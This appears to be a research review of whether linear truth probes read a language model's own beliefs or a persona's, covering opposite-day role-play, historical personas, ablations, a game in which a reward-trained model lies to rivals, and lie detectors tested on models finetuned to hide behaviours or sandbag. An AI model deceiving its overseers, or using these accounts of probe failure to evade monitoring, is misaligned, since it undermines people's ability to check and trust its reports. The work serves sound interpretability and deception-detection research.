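A model told to pretend that honey spoils can pass behavioural tests of belief. A truth probe might expose the pretence, but only if its readings still track what the model represents as true during the role-play. Three studies tested this, and their results appear to conflict. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that readings on the topic of a conversation could invert. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that when a model was prompted to play a historical figure, probes still read the figure's false beliefs as false. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found that a persona changed both the readings and the answers, but that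 what the probes read played little part in producing the answers.

The disagreement matters for the developer's $10,000 promise because a model that reads the promise is normally already playing the role of a company's assistant. That character might trust the company. A probe could then detect the character's trust, regardless of how likely the model itself considers the payment to be.

### Opposite day

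Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned open model from Google. They wrote yes-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. The generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. They put each question in the user's turn and each of the two answers in the assistant's turn, then recorded the activation over the word "Yes" or "No". Supplying the answers themselves let them record activations even for answers the model would never give. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to find the truth direction.

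They summarised the readings with a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's output for answer a to question q before the sigmoid, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the right and wrong answers, then

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

In an invented example, a probe scores the right answers to two questions 2.0 and 1.5, and the wrong ones −1.0 and −0.5. The margin, which sums the differences between right and wrong answers, is 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0. If the right answers later score −0.5 and 0 while the wrong ones score 1.0 and 0.5, the margin is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2.0, and the probe ranks both pairs backwards. A context that raises every score equally leaves the margin unchanged, so using the margin avoids part of the calibration problem.

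In the "opposite day" test, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply plays along and denies that it is opposite day. Two example questions with reversed answers follow. The probe's separation of right from wrong answers weakened after the announcement and reversed after the examples, so the probe classified wrong answers as factual. A direction fitted on ethical questions reversed too, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

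The probe's direction had probably captured the answer expected of Gemma, since a game of opposite day is unlikely to have changed what the model represented about sound in a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues considered the same explanation and refitted the probe to address it. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and labelled the answers by the facts rather than the rules of the game.

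As a toy example of why this helps, suppose an activation has two entries, one for whether an answer is expected and a smaller one for whether that answer is true.

| Setting | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Opposite day | (−3, 1) | (3, −1) |

A mass-mean direction fitted without a prompt is (3, 1) − (−3, −1) = (6, 2). On opposite day, it scores the true answer −16 and the false answer 16, so the signs are reversed. If the researcher pools both settings, the true answers average (0, 1) and the false ones (0, −1), which makes the direction (0, 2). This direction scores true answers 2 and false answers −2 in both settings, because the first entry, which represents the expected answer, cancels out.

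### Conversations that inverted the readings

Lampinen and colleagues then applied the refitted direction to longer conversations. One was a published exchange in which a person discusses consciousness with another language model. The other was a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres in some Indian traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, so the researchers changed the model's name to Gemma and replayed each script as if the exchange had taken place.

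The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. For questions about the subject under discussion it turned negative. After the conversation about consciousness, for example, the answer "Yes" to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) read as more factual than "No". Gemma's accuracy on the same sets of questions changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
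|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The fall to 63.3% on identity suggests that playing a god affected related subjects as well as the one under discussion. The results for chakras are easier to interpret than those for consciousness, where the "right" answer depends on the researchers' view of a disputed question.

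When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages almost the same, the readings inverted again. Choosing a different layer would not have avoided the problem, because the inversion appeared at the layers where the probe first became reliable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later ones. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker inversion, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Contrast-consistent search was even less robust, often doing worse than chance after a conversation, even on generic questions.

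Another script had two copies of a language model argue about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the readings flipped back and forth with the side the model was taking. New arguments can change a reader's credence, but they wouldn't make it flip each time the speaker changed. The chakras readings also moved substantially back towards the facts after the researchers added just one exchange, in which the user said the model was under evaluation and asked it to review its answers, and the scripted reply criticised them. The margin remained negative, however. The margin on generic questions fell as well, while Gemma's accuracy on them stayed high at 94.8%, so a reading can weaken without a matching change in the answers.

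Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, scripted as the model's reply to a request, barely changed them. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. This is evidence that textual plausibility isn't the whole explanation, since a long story about a conscious Gemma also makes sentences about a conscious Gemma more likely.

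Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play, not as changes in the model's knowledge. A more specific possibility is that the refitted direction tracks what the speaking character believes. On opposite day, the character knows the right answer and states the reverse, so such a direction would pass the refit. In the chakras conversation, the character believes what it says, so the reading would invert. The reading would also swing during the argument but hold steady on generic facts, because a believer in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

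The data don't settle whether the refitted direction tracks truth. Adding one kind of reversal to the training set makes a probe robust only to that kind, and the direction could still track the expected answer when the context sets the expectation more subtly. A probe that passes the opposite-day test may still fail on a model playing an assistant that trusts its developer.

A researcher could apply the two-sided argument to promises by having the model argue in alternate messages that the developer will pay and that it won't, with no new facts about the developer. If the probe's reading on "The charity will receive $10,000" changes with the side the model is arguing, the reading reflects the role more than any stable belief.

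A prior conversation could also change the effect of steering. Readings taken over an answer come too late to influence it, so the researchers fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer, to predict whether the right answer was "Yes". With no prior conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it had its usual effect. A developer who confirms that steering works in one long conversation therefore can't assume that it will work in another.

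### Historical personas

Sturgeon and colleagues chose roles whose beliefs they could look up. Their 15 main personas were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they had a language model write 120 statements in each of several categories. Four of these vary whether a claim is true and whether the persona would accept it, and Sturgeon and colleagues illustrate them with Darwin:

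| Status today | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False | An invisible aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood, which cover similar subjects. If the probe's reading tracks the model's stored knowledge, it should stay low for both, but if it tracks the persona's belief, it should rise for the aether and stay low for the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

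The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. In one condition, a system prompt gave the persona's identity, period, manner of speech and limits of knowledge. In another, the prompt contained up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the first person, without naming the persona. A second model judged whether Llama had taken on the role. When asked about its name, birthplace and similar matters, Llama took on the role in every response with the system prompt and in about half with 32 biographical answers.

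Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from *The Geometry of Truth*, without chat formatting. For the prompted personas, they used this probe without retraining it. They put each statement in the user's turn and applied the probe to its last token, so the model received the statements the same way it would receive a promise.

The system prompt lowered the probe's readings for every category of statement, including plain truths, but lowered those for the persona's false beliefs least. At layer 56, readings for these beliefs fell by 0.86 less, in the probe's raw units, than readings for the matched falsehoods. The difference was positive for all 15 personas, but the persona's false beliefs still read well below true statements. In Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, the corresponding effect was only 0.033 on the calibrated 0-to-1 scale, and it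 was positive for nine of the 15 personas.

Some of the effect in Llama came from adding text of any kind. With 32 biographical answers, the persona's beliefs rose by 0.88 raw units relative to the matched falsehoods at layer 30. The gain was 0.67 with answers about other personas and 0.33 with encyclopaedia-style facts. Schouten and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant premises changed probe readings in Llama 2. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a gain.

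The layer 30 figures should also be treated with some caution. Sturgeon and colleagues put ordinary true and false statements into a chat format, and the frozen probe ranked them no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56 it ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.92, so the system prompt result at that layer is more reliable than the comparison of biographies.

They also checked whether the readings tracked acceptance by the persona in general. A separate probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2% accuracy, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe was probably not just detecting period subject matter. The result is weaker evidence about whether the truth probe tracks the speaker's belief, because a model might represent "Darwin's contemporaries believed this" along one direction and still shift its truth readings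 along another when it plays Darwin.

### How far training moved the readings

The same study provides a comparison for judging how large a change in a reading is. Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned copies of Llama on 300 in-character answers for each persona. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that starts from a written description of a character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer in-character answers over its usual ones, then finetunes it on the character's reflections about itself.

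For comparison, they trained Llama on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Llama then gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions, up from 0%.

To test behaviour, the researchers put a false claim in the model's own earlier message and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama, with the change in the probe's reading on the calibrated scale.

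| Training | Change in reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona finetuning raised the probe's readings for period beliefs from about 0.38 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Both readings are below the midpoint. Even without a persona, the probe placed these falsehoods well above 0, possibly because they sound plausible. A promise could get a reading of 0.4 for the same reason.

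Modesty in the characters cannot fully explain the low rate of defence, because across the personas the finetuned models defended truths that the period accepted 64.9% of the time. It may still explain some cases. Sturgeon and colleagues describe a finetuned Darwin that asserted the existence of the aether and, when challenged, said that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The researchers had included modesty in their description of Darwin.

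Open Character Training changed the probe readings more than prompting or persona finetuning did. Its figure of +0.12 is the rise in readings for period beliefs relative to matched falsehoods, so it is not strictly comparable with the figures for the other two methods. Open Character Training also lowered Llama's readings for truths that the persona's period rejected, while prompting and persona finetuning produced no significant extra fall for such truths. Models trained with Open Character Training denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did.

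The amount of training doesn't explain why emergent misalignment had the largest effect. Training Llama on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice raised the readings by 0.44, while training it on the same number of examples for one character, the mathematician Ada Lovelace, raised them by 0.17. The model trained on bad medical advice defended its claims 45.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the Lovelace model.

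The results for emergent misalignment need more care when used for comparison, because the rise in probe readings and the rates of defence were measured on different statements. The rise of 0.28 is an average for two kinds of falsehood, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the rates of 56% and 82% cover 13 categories, including ordinary facts. Readings for false statements of ordinary fact rose by only 0.01. The misaligned models still often defended these statements and reasoned from them, which shows that a model can defend a claim its probe reads as false.

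In the persona-finetuned models, the readings for single statements helped predict whether the model would defend them. The rate of defence rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average reading to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The relationship held when the researchers used the change in each reading instead of its level, so it was not only due to some statements being more plausible than others. In the misaligned Llama, readings did not predict defence within categories.

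These figures also depend on the averages for true and false statements, which set the ends of the scale. Open Character Training rotated the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues compared several ways of scoring Llama at layer 56. With the original probe and averages, scores for period beliefs rose by 0.04 relative to the matched falsehoods. With the same direction and activations, but averages measured in the trained model, they rose by 0.39.

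Calibration alone made a tenfold difference, which weakens any claim that a role barely moved the readings. The prompted personas raise the same problem because the system prompt also shifted the readings for ordinary truths and falsehoods. The scale therefore needs new averages of those readings under each persona prompt.

### Removing the truth directions

Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of falsehoods from that period true, up from 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth-probe readings on these falsehoods also moved towards "true". By themselves, these results would suggest that the persona changed what the models represented as true, and that this change led to the new answers.

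Ghosh tested that explanation by ablation, which means removing a direction from the model's activations. For an activation x, measured from the overall mean, and a truth direction θ, the standard calculation is

x′ = x − [(x · θ) / (θ · θ)] θ

In the earlier toy model, θ is (3, 1) and the centred activation for the promise is (0.2, 0.4). The dot product of the two is 1, and θ · θ is 10, so

x′ = (0.2, 0.4) − 0.1 × (3, 1) = (−0.1, 0.3)

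The dot product of x′ with θ is 0. Every other statement now also scores 0, whether true or false, and the rest of each activation is unchanged. If the persona changes the answers by moving activations along θ, removing the component along θ should undo most of the change.

Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a model called 5% of the falsehoods true without the persona and 65% with it, the effect would be 60 percentage points. A 13% reduction would leave an effect of about 52 points, so the model would still call about 57% of the falsehoods true.

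The persona text therefore seems to affect the probe's reading and the model's answer separately. It moves the activation along the truth direction, which changes the reading, and it also changes some other feature that produces most of the new answers. The reading and the answer rise together because the persona text affects both.

Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position of the generated answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The high correlation therefore shows mainly that the activation contains information about the answer, not that the probe measures what produced it. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and in tests with LoRA, a finetuning method that trains only a small number of parameters.

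Ghosh's result need not contradict the finding of Marks and Tegmark that adding a truth direction to a false statement can make a model label it TRUE, although the two seem to conflict. Adding the direction tests whether a large shift along it is enough to change the answer, while removing it tests whether the answer depends on it. The persona in Ghosh's experiment may change the answer in some other way.

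Ghosh is more confident that the persona has these effects than about the mechanism, and the results cover only linear probes. A weak effect from ablation shows that the model's answers depend very little on the directions the probes found, but they may still depend on other representations of truth. The model may hold the same information in several directions, or in a form that no linear probe can find, and use what remains after the ablation. Interpreting the result also requires removing the same directions while the model answers ordinary questions without a persona. If its factual answers get much worse, the persona has probably bypassed a signal that the model normally uses. If they stay the same, the directions may have had little influence on its answers to begin with.

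For a promise, the ablation would test whether the model uses the representation, as it must for the representation to count as a belief. Suppose a system prompt casts the model as a loyal assistant, and both its answer about the payment and the probe's reading become more favourable. If the answer stays favourable after the researcher removes the truth direction, the reading has not explained the answer. Repeating the ablation on the choice between a small donation and the promised $10,000 would be more important, because the role might make the model say "yes" regardless of what the probe reads, while the model's choice still depended on it.

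### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Feature | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Ghosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Built up over a conversation | Historical persona | Scholar living in 1500 |
| Claims | Consciousness and chakras | False beliefs of the persona's period | False beliefs from 1500 |
| Token read | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn | Last token of a statement in the user's turn | Includes the generated answer |
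| Measure | Right answer minus wrong answer | Change relative to average truths and falsehoods, or to matched falsehoods | Change in readings and answers, before and after ablation |
| Readings under the role | Inverted on the topic | Small, selective change when prompted | Moved towards "true" |

The results may differ because the probes read different tokens. A reading over "Yes" in the assistant's turn comes from a model that has just answered in character, while a reading at the end of a user's statement comes before the model has to take a position. In the ablations in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a truth probe tested on personas that contradict the facts scored 0.628, close to chance, when it read the last token of the statement, and 0.900 when it read the marker that ends the turn. This suggests that the choice of token can determine whether a probe works under a persona,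 but it doesn't show that reading a later token would make the readings in Llama follow the persona's beliefs.

Poulis and colleagues found that the question "Is the following correct?" barely changed the truth direction unless a cue for the answer came after the statement. A probe fitted at the point of answering may therefore use a different direction from one fitted on plain statements, which is a second reason to expect different results from the two positions.

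It seems to matter less whose turn contains the statement. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they rescored them with Slocum and colleagues' method, which puts the statement in the assistant's turn. This check doesn't reproduce the design with yes-no questions, where a single word commits the model to a position, but it makes the turn alone an unlikely explanation.

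The measures could make similar readings look different, as in this invented example:

| Reading | Outside the role | In the role | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 0.38 | 0.43 | +0.05 |
| True answer | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| True minus false | 0.22 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

The reading for the false answer hardly changed, but a researcher who reported the margin instead would say that the readings had inverted.

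The data on historical personas, however, suggest that no hidden inversion occurred there. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the probe's readings by about 1.2 raw units for truths that the persona's period rejected, and by about 0.9 for falsehoods that it accepted. The margin between them therefore shrank by only about 0.3, from roughly 1.3 if the published baseline comes from the same layer. This evidence is weak because the probe worked poorly in chat format at that layer.

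The content of the context better explains the contrast between conversations and historical personas. By the end of the chakras conversation, the model has apparently made many claims about chakras in its own voice. A prompt that describes Darwin need not mention the aether, so the model must infer what Darwin would have believed about it. The small effect of stories shows that mentioning a subject is not enough to invert a reading, and the swings during the argument show that the current speaker's side matters more than the total of what both sides have said. Inverting a reading may require the model to commit to claims repeatedly in its own voice.

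The claims also differ in how settled they are. Without a conversation, Gemma correctly answered 77.8% of the questions about chakras and 86.4% of those about consciousness, compared with 99.0% for general facts. Role-play may invert readings more easily where the model's knowledge is weaker. If so, readings on a promise would be especially easy to change, since the model has no knowledge of the outcome.

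Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the two studies of historical beliefs. Much like Sturgeon and colleagues, Ghosh used a short role description and falsehoods from a past period, and both studies tested Llama and Qwen models. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference either, because larger Gemma models showed larger changes, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama should have been more affected by its role, not less.

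The two studies may disagree partly in emphasis. In both, the readings for period beliefs moved toward the persona's view, at least relative to other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues stress that this movement is small compared with the distance between truth and falsehood, but that comparison depends heavily on calibration. Ghosh's ablations also help explain how a model can produce fluent statements of a character's beliefs while its readings hardly move. This could happen if a persona changes answers mostly through something other than the representation the probes read.

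Researchers also disagree about what a probe reading means. Sturgeon and colleagues treat readings that stay low as evidence that role-play leaves a model's view of the facts intact. Lampinen and colleagues saw readings invert and also concluded that the model was only playing a role. If a low reading under a persona shows disbelief, an inverted reading after a conversation should be some evidence of belief. But if readings can invert when the model is only playing a role, a low reading under a persona is weaker evidence of what the model itself believes.

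A single experiment could remove most of the differences in design between studies. It would use one model, one persona prompt and one set of false claims, each paired with its true counterpart. The researcher would apply the probe at the end of the statement in both the user's and the assistant's turn, and at the yes-no answer, and would measure the average readings for known truths and falsehoods under the same persona. Repeating the ablation at each position would show which readings, if any, the answers depend on. For promises, the same design could compare a trusting assistant persona with a suspicious one, given identical evidence about the developer. If the reading differed as much between these personas as between an honest and a dishonest developer, it would be of little use for measuring credence.

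## Experiments that separate the truth from the expected answer

Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" test separated the true answer from the expected one in a single conversation. Jayabahu (2026) built a controlled experiment on the same idea in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial (for example, K for 1 and L for 0), so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

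### Two labels that always agree

| Who asks | Prescribed answer if the bit is 0 | Prescribed answer if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally | 0 | 1 |
| A rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model answers honestly. On these trials the prescribed answer always equals the true bit, so labelling the trials with either one produces the same training data and therefore the same probe. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show whether it measures the true bit or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

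On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which ties the probe's two AUROCs together. Let s₁ be its score on a random rival trial whose bit is 1, and s₀ its score on a random rival trial whose bit is 0. As a detector of the true bit, its AUROC is the chance that s₁ is higher. The prescribed answer is 1 when the bit is 0, so as a detector of the prescribed answer, its AUROC is the chance that s₀ is higher. If a tie counts as half for each side, then

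P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) = 1

For example, suppose two rival trials with a bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The 1 scores higher than the 0 in only one of the four possible pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. In the last layer, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC for the true bit on rival trials was 0.006, averaged over three training runs. Because the prescribed answer on those trials is the opposite of the true bit, the same probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 0.994. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together and labelled with the true bit, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned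 to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The two probes' directions had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 in four of the reward-trained models, so the second was not simply the first with its sign reversed.

The ally-fitted probe does not always follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, training went wrong, and they gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. Their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. A probe fitted where the two labels agree can therefore follow either the truth or the prescribed answer, and a researcher who has only ally trials can't tell in advance which.

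A probe's accuracy can also depend on the layer. In the Gemma model, the probe fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers but began to fail at around layer 24 of 42. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar pattern in models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. Probes fitted on Alice's prompts usually matched the correct answer on Bob's prompts in the middle layers, but sometimes matched the model's output in later ones.

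One of their tasks also bears on whether a probe tracks the speaker's belief. It asked questions such as "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" The models had learned that Bob says "yes" for cities east of Greenwich, so his answer for Sydney is "yes". On the harder questions, a logistic regression probe fitted on Alice's easier ones closed 90% of the gap between tracking Bob's answers and tracking the correct ones. The probe mostly detected where the city is, even though the question asked what Bob thinks. However, the models could have learned where cities are during training, and they have no such knowledge of whether a developer will pay.

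### Refitted and frozen probes on the same trials

Refitting a probe for each prompt can produce differences that look like changes in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it frozen, and also fitted a new probe for each of the other fourteen wordings on that wording's ally trials.

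The refitted probes' AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000. Under the wording where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual accuracy check couldn't distinguish them. Differences in the model's behaviour didn't explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores, which were 0.998 and 0.080 under two wordings where the model deceived rivals about 80% of the time.

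If a researcher refits a probe for an honest developer's prompt and again for a dishonest one's, the reading could fall because of the refitting, even if the model's credence is the same in both. Using the same frozen probe for both prompts avoids this problem, but the probe may not transfer from one to the other. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted where the prompt stated the bit to a version where the model had to work the bit out, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The safest course is to report both frozen and refitted results, and to treat a large gap between them as a sign that neither is yet interpretable.

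### What the prompt states and what the model believes

Jayabahu acknowledges limits to these results. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, including some labelled rival trials, which was twice as many as the ally-fitted probe had. The comparison therefore shows that the true bit can be recovered, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The main results also come from a single game with one-letter answers.

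The most important limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 may be reading a retained copy of that text. Jayabahu claims only that a linear probe can recover the bit, not that the model holds a belief about it.

This limit applies to claims in a prompt. A model that completely distrusts a developer must still represent what the developer promised, or it couldn't answer questions about the offer. A probe could therefore detect with perfect accuracy whether a prompt promises $10,000, even if the model's credence that the money will be paid is 0.1.

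Jayabahu's own argument about labels also applies to what the prompt asserts. The system prompt never misstates the bit, so "the bit is 1" and "the prompt states that the bit is 1" have the same label on every trial, whoever asks. Adding rival trials separates the truth from the prescribed answer but not from what the prompt asserts. Separating the truth from the prompt's assertion would require trials in which the prompt states the wrong bit and other evidence reveals the error.

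In a further experiment, the prompts never state the bit, so the model must work it out by comparing two numbers. For example, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial did no better than chance up to layer 16, then reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay is good evidence that the probe was not just reading a copied word. But the model answered only 73% of ally questions correctly and deceived rivals on only 55% of trials, so the result is less clean than the main one.

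The rule had to vary for this to work. When Jayabahu always used "more than", the bit depended only on which queue held the larger number. A probe fitted on those prompts reached an AUROC of 1.000 as early as layer 8, but its AUROC fell to 0.000 in layers 16 and 20 when the rule changed to "fewer than", because it had learned which queue was larger. A probe for promises could rely on a similar cue, such as a large bank balance, and would look accurate until a prompt mentioned even larger debts.

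Recovering a bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. In the reward-trained Gemma model, steering along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. In a model that had only received instructions, steering along that kind of direction at layer 32 gave truthful answers to rivals on 37% to 52% of trials where the bit was 1. With the ally-fitted direction, the range was 16% to 93%. The direction fitted on both kinds of trial was therefore better for reading the truth but had less influence on the answers. This agrees with Ghosh's ablations, although steering every trial the same way may only have favoured one answer over the other.

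A probe fitted with correctness labels might track whether the model judges an answer to be right, rather than whether it is right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this by having four models answer mathematics and film questions, then asking each model whether it believed its answer. The informative cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu fitted a direction on one subject using only correctness labels and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons, the endorsed wrong answers scored higher than the rejected right ones.

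This is a failure for a truth detector but mildly encouraging for measuring credence, because a model's judgement of an answer is closer to its credence than the answer's correctness is. Lu recorded the activations before asking for the judgement, so they did not encode an upcoming "yes". But the judgement was still a "yes" or "no" from the model, and a model can endorse its earlier answer because an assistant is expected to be consistent.

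### Checking beliefs without the probe

Testing a belief probe requires cases where the researcher already knows what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that such cases are scarcer than earlier work had assumed. They count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model trained to state that the sky is green may not be lying, since it might come to believe the claim or might learn the words as a reflex.

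A survey of seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to conceal something found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For several families, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One group acknowledged that its models, trained to underperform on tests, probably did not think of themselves as underperforming. The strongest evidence came from a family of models that assumed a particular gender for the user but denied knowing it. Even in that family, the version trained to assume the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on new tasks.

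Asking the models would not have settled the matter, because many of these test models were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which gave unreliable reports about itself even before the extra training. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective, and confessed falsely on 4 of 22 questions of this kind.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built their own 13 test models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before answering. For each type of hidden behaviour, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and how to deny it, and collected the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the responses. They then finetuned the Qwen model on the edited responses without the system prompt. One finetuned model writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman, then answers that it has no information about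 her gender.

They checked the beliefs in two ways without using a probe. First, they discarded responses whose written reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief. The models could have learned to imitate such reasoning from their training text, so they also gave two of the three families new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question did not mention it. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of these tasks with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of disguised problems.

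The detectors worked well when a prompt told a model to lie but much worse on the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
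| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A model that judged the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. Part of the first probe's drop in performance is a calibration problem. Its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked lies above honest answers most of the time, but the cut-off, which the researchers had set on ordinary responses, no longer separated them.

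In one control, Cooney and colleagues stated in the prompt that the user was a woman, instead of training the model to believe it, and told the model to deny knowing it. The probe on the answer still did no better than guessing, so finetuning alone can't explain its failure. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused that probe's later drop.

The probe could have reached that 0.85 by detecting a conflict between the prompt and the answer, whatever the model's credence in the user's gender, so the result doesn't show that a probe can detect belief in something a model has only read. Cooney and colleagues themselves note that researchers usually assume a model believes the facts in its prompt, and that this assumption is doubtful when those facts seem false or implausible.

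Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an example of how belief may vary with plausibility. When a prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, they found it hard to make Gemini drop the claim. This was much easier when the prompt was an elaborate spy story or an instruction to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt changed what the model believed. The evidence is purely behavioural, so it can't exclude very persistent role-play, but it does show that we can't assume a model treats every sentence in its prompt the same way.

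Newer probes have reversed part of the negative result. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on about 163,000 conversations and report that they work very well in the setting where the earlier ones struggled. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. The probe separated the true denials from the lies with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the conversations had the same form. The activations must therefore have contained information that the simpler probes missed.

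These probes are still unsuitable for testing whether a model believes a promise, because Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement whenever the prompt contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a software tool. This rule is reasonable for catching an agent that misreports its own work. But if a researcher treated a developer's promise as clear evidence, a model that doubted the promise and said so would get the label "knowing falsehood". A probe trained on such labels would learn to ignore the doubt that the researcher wants to detect.

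Their second criterion for belief is more useful here. If some pressure in the prompt is expected to make the model deny a statement, the researcher removes only that pressure and asks again. For the promise, the researcher asks about the payment once with the instruction to sound confident in the company and once without it. The method fails if the model still has a general tendency to agree with developers when the instruction is removed.

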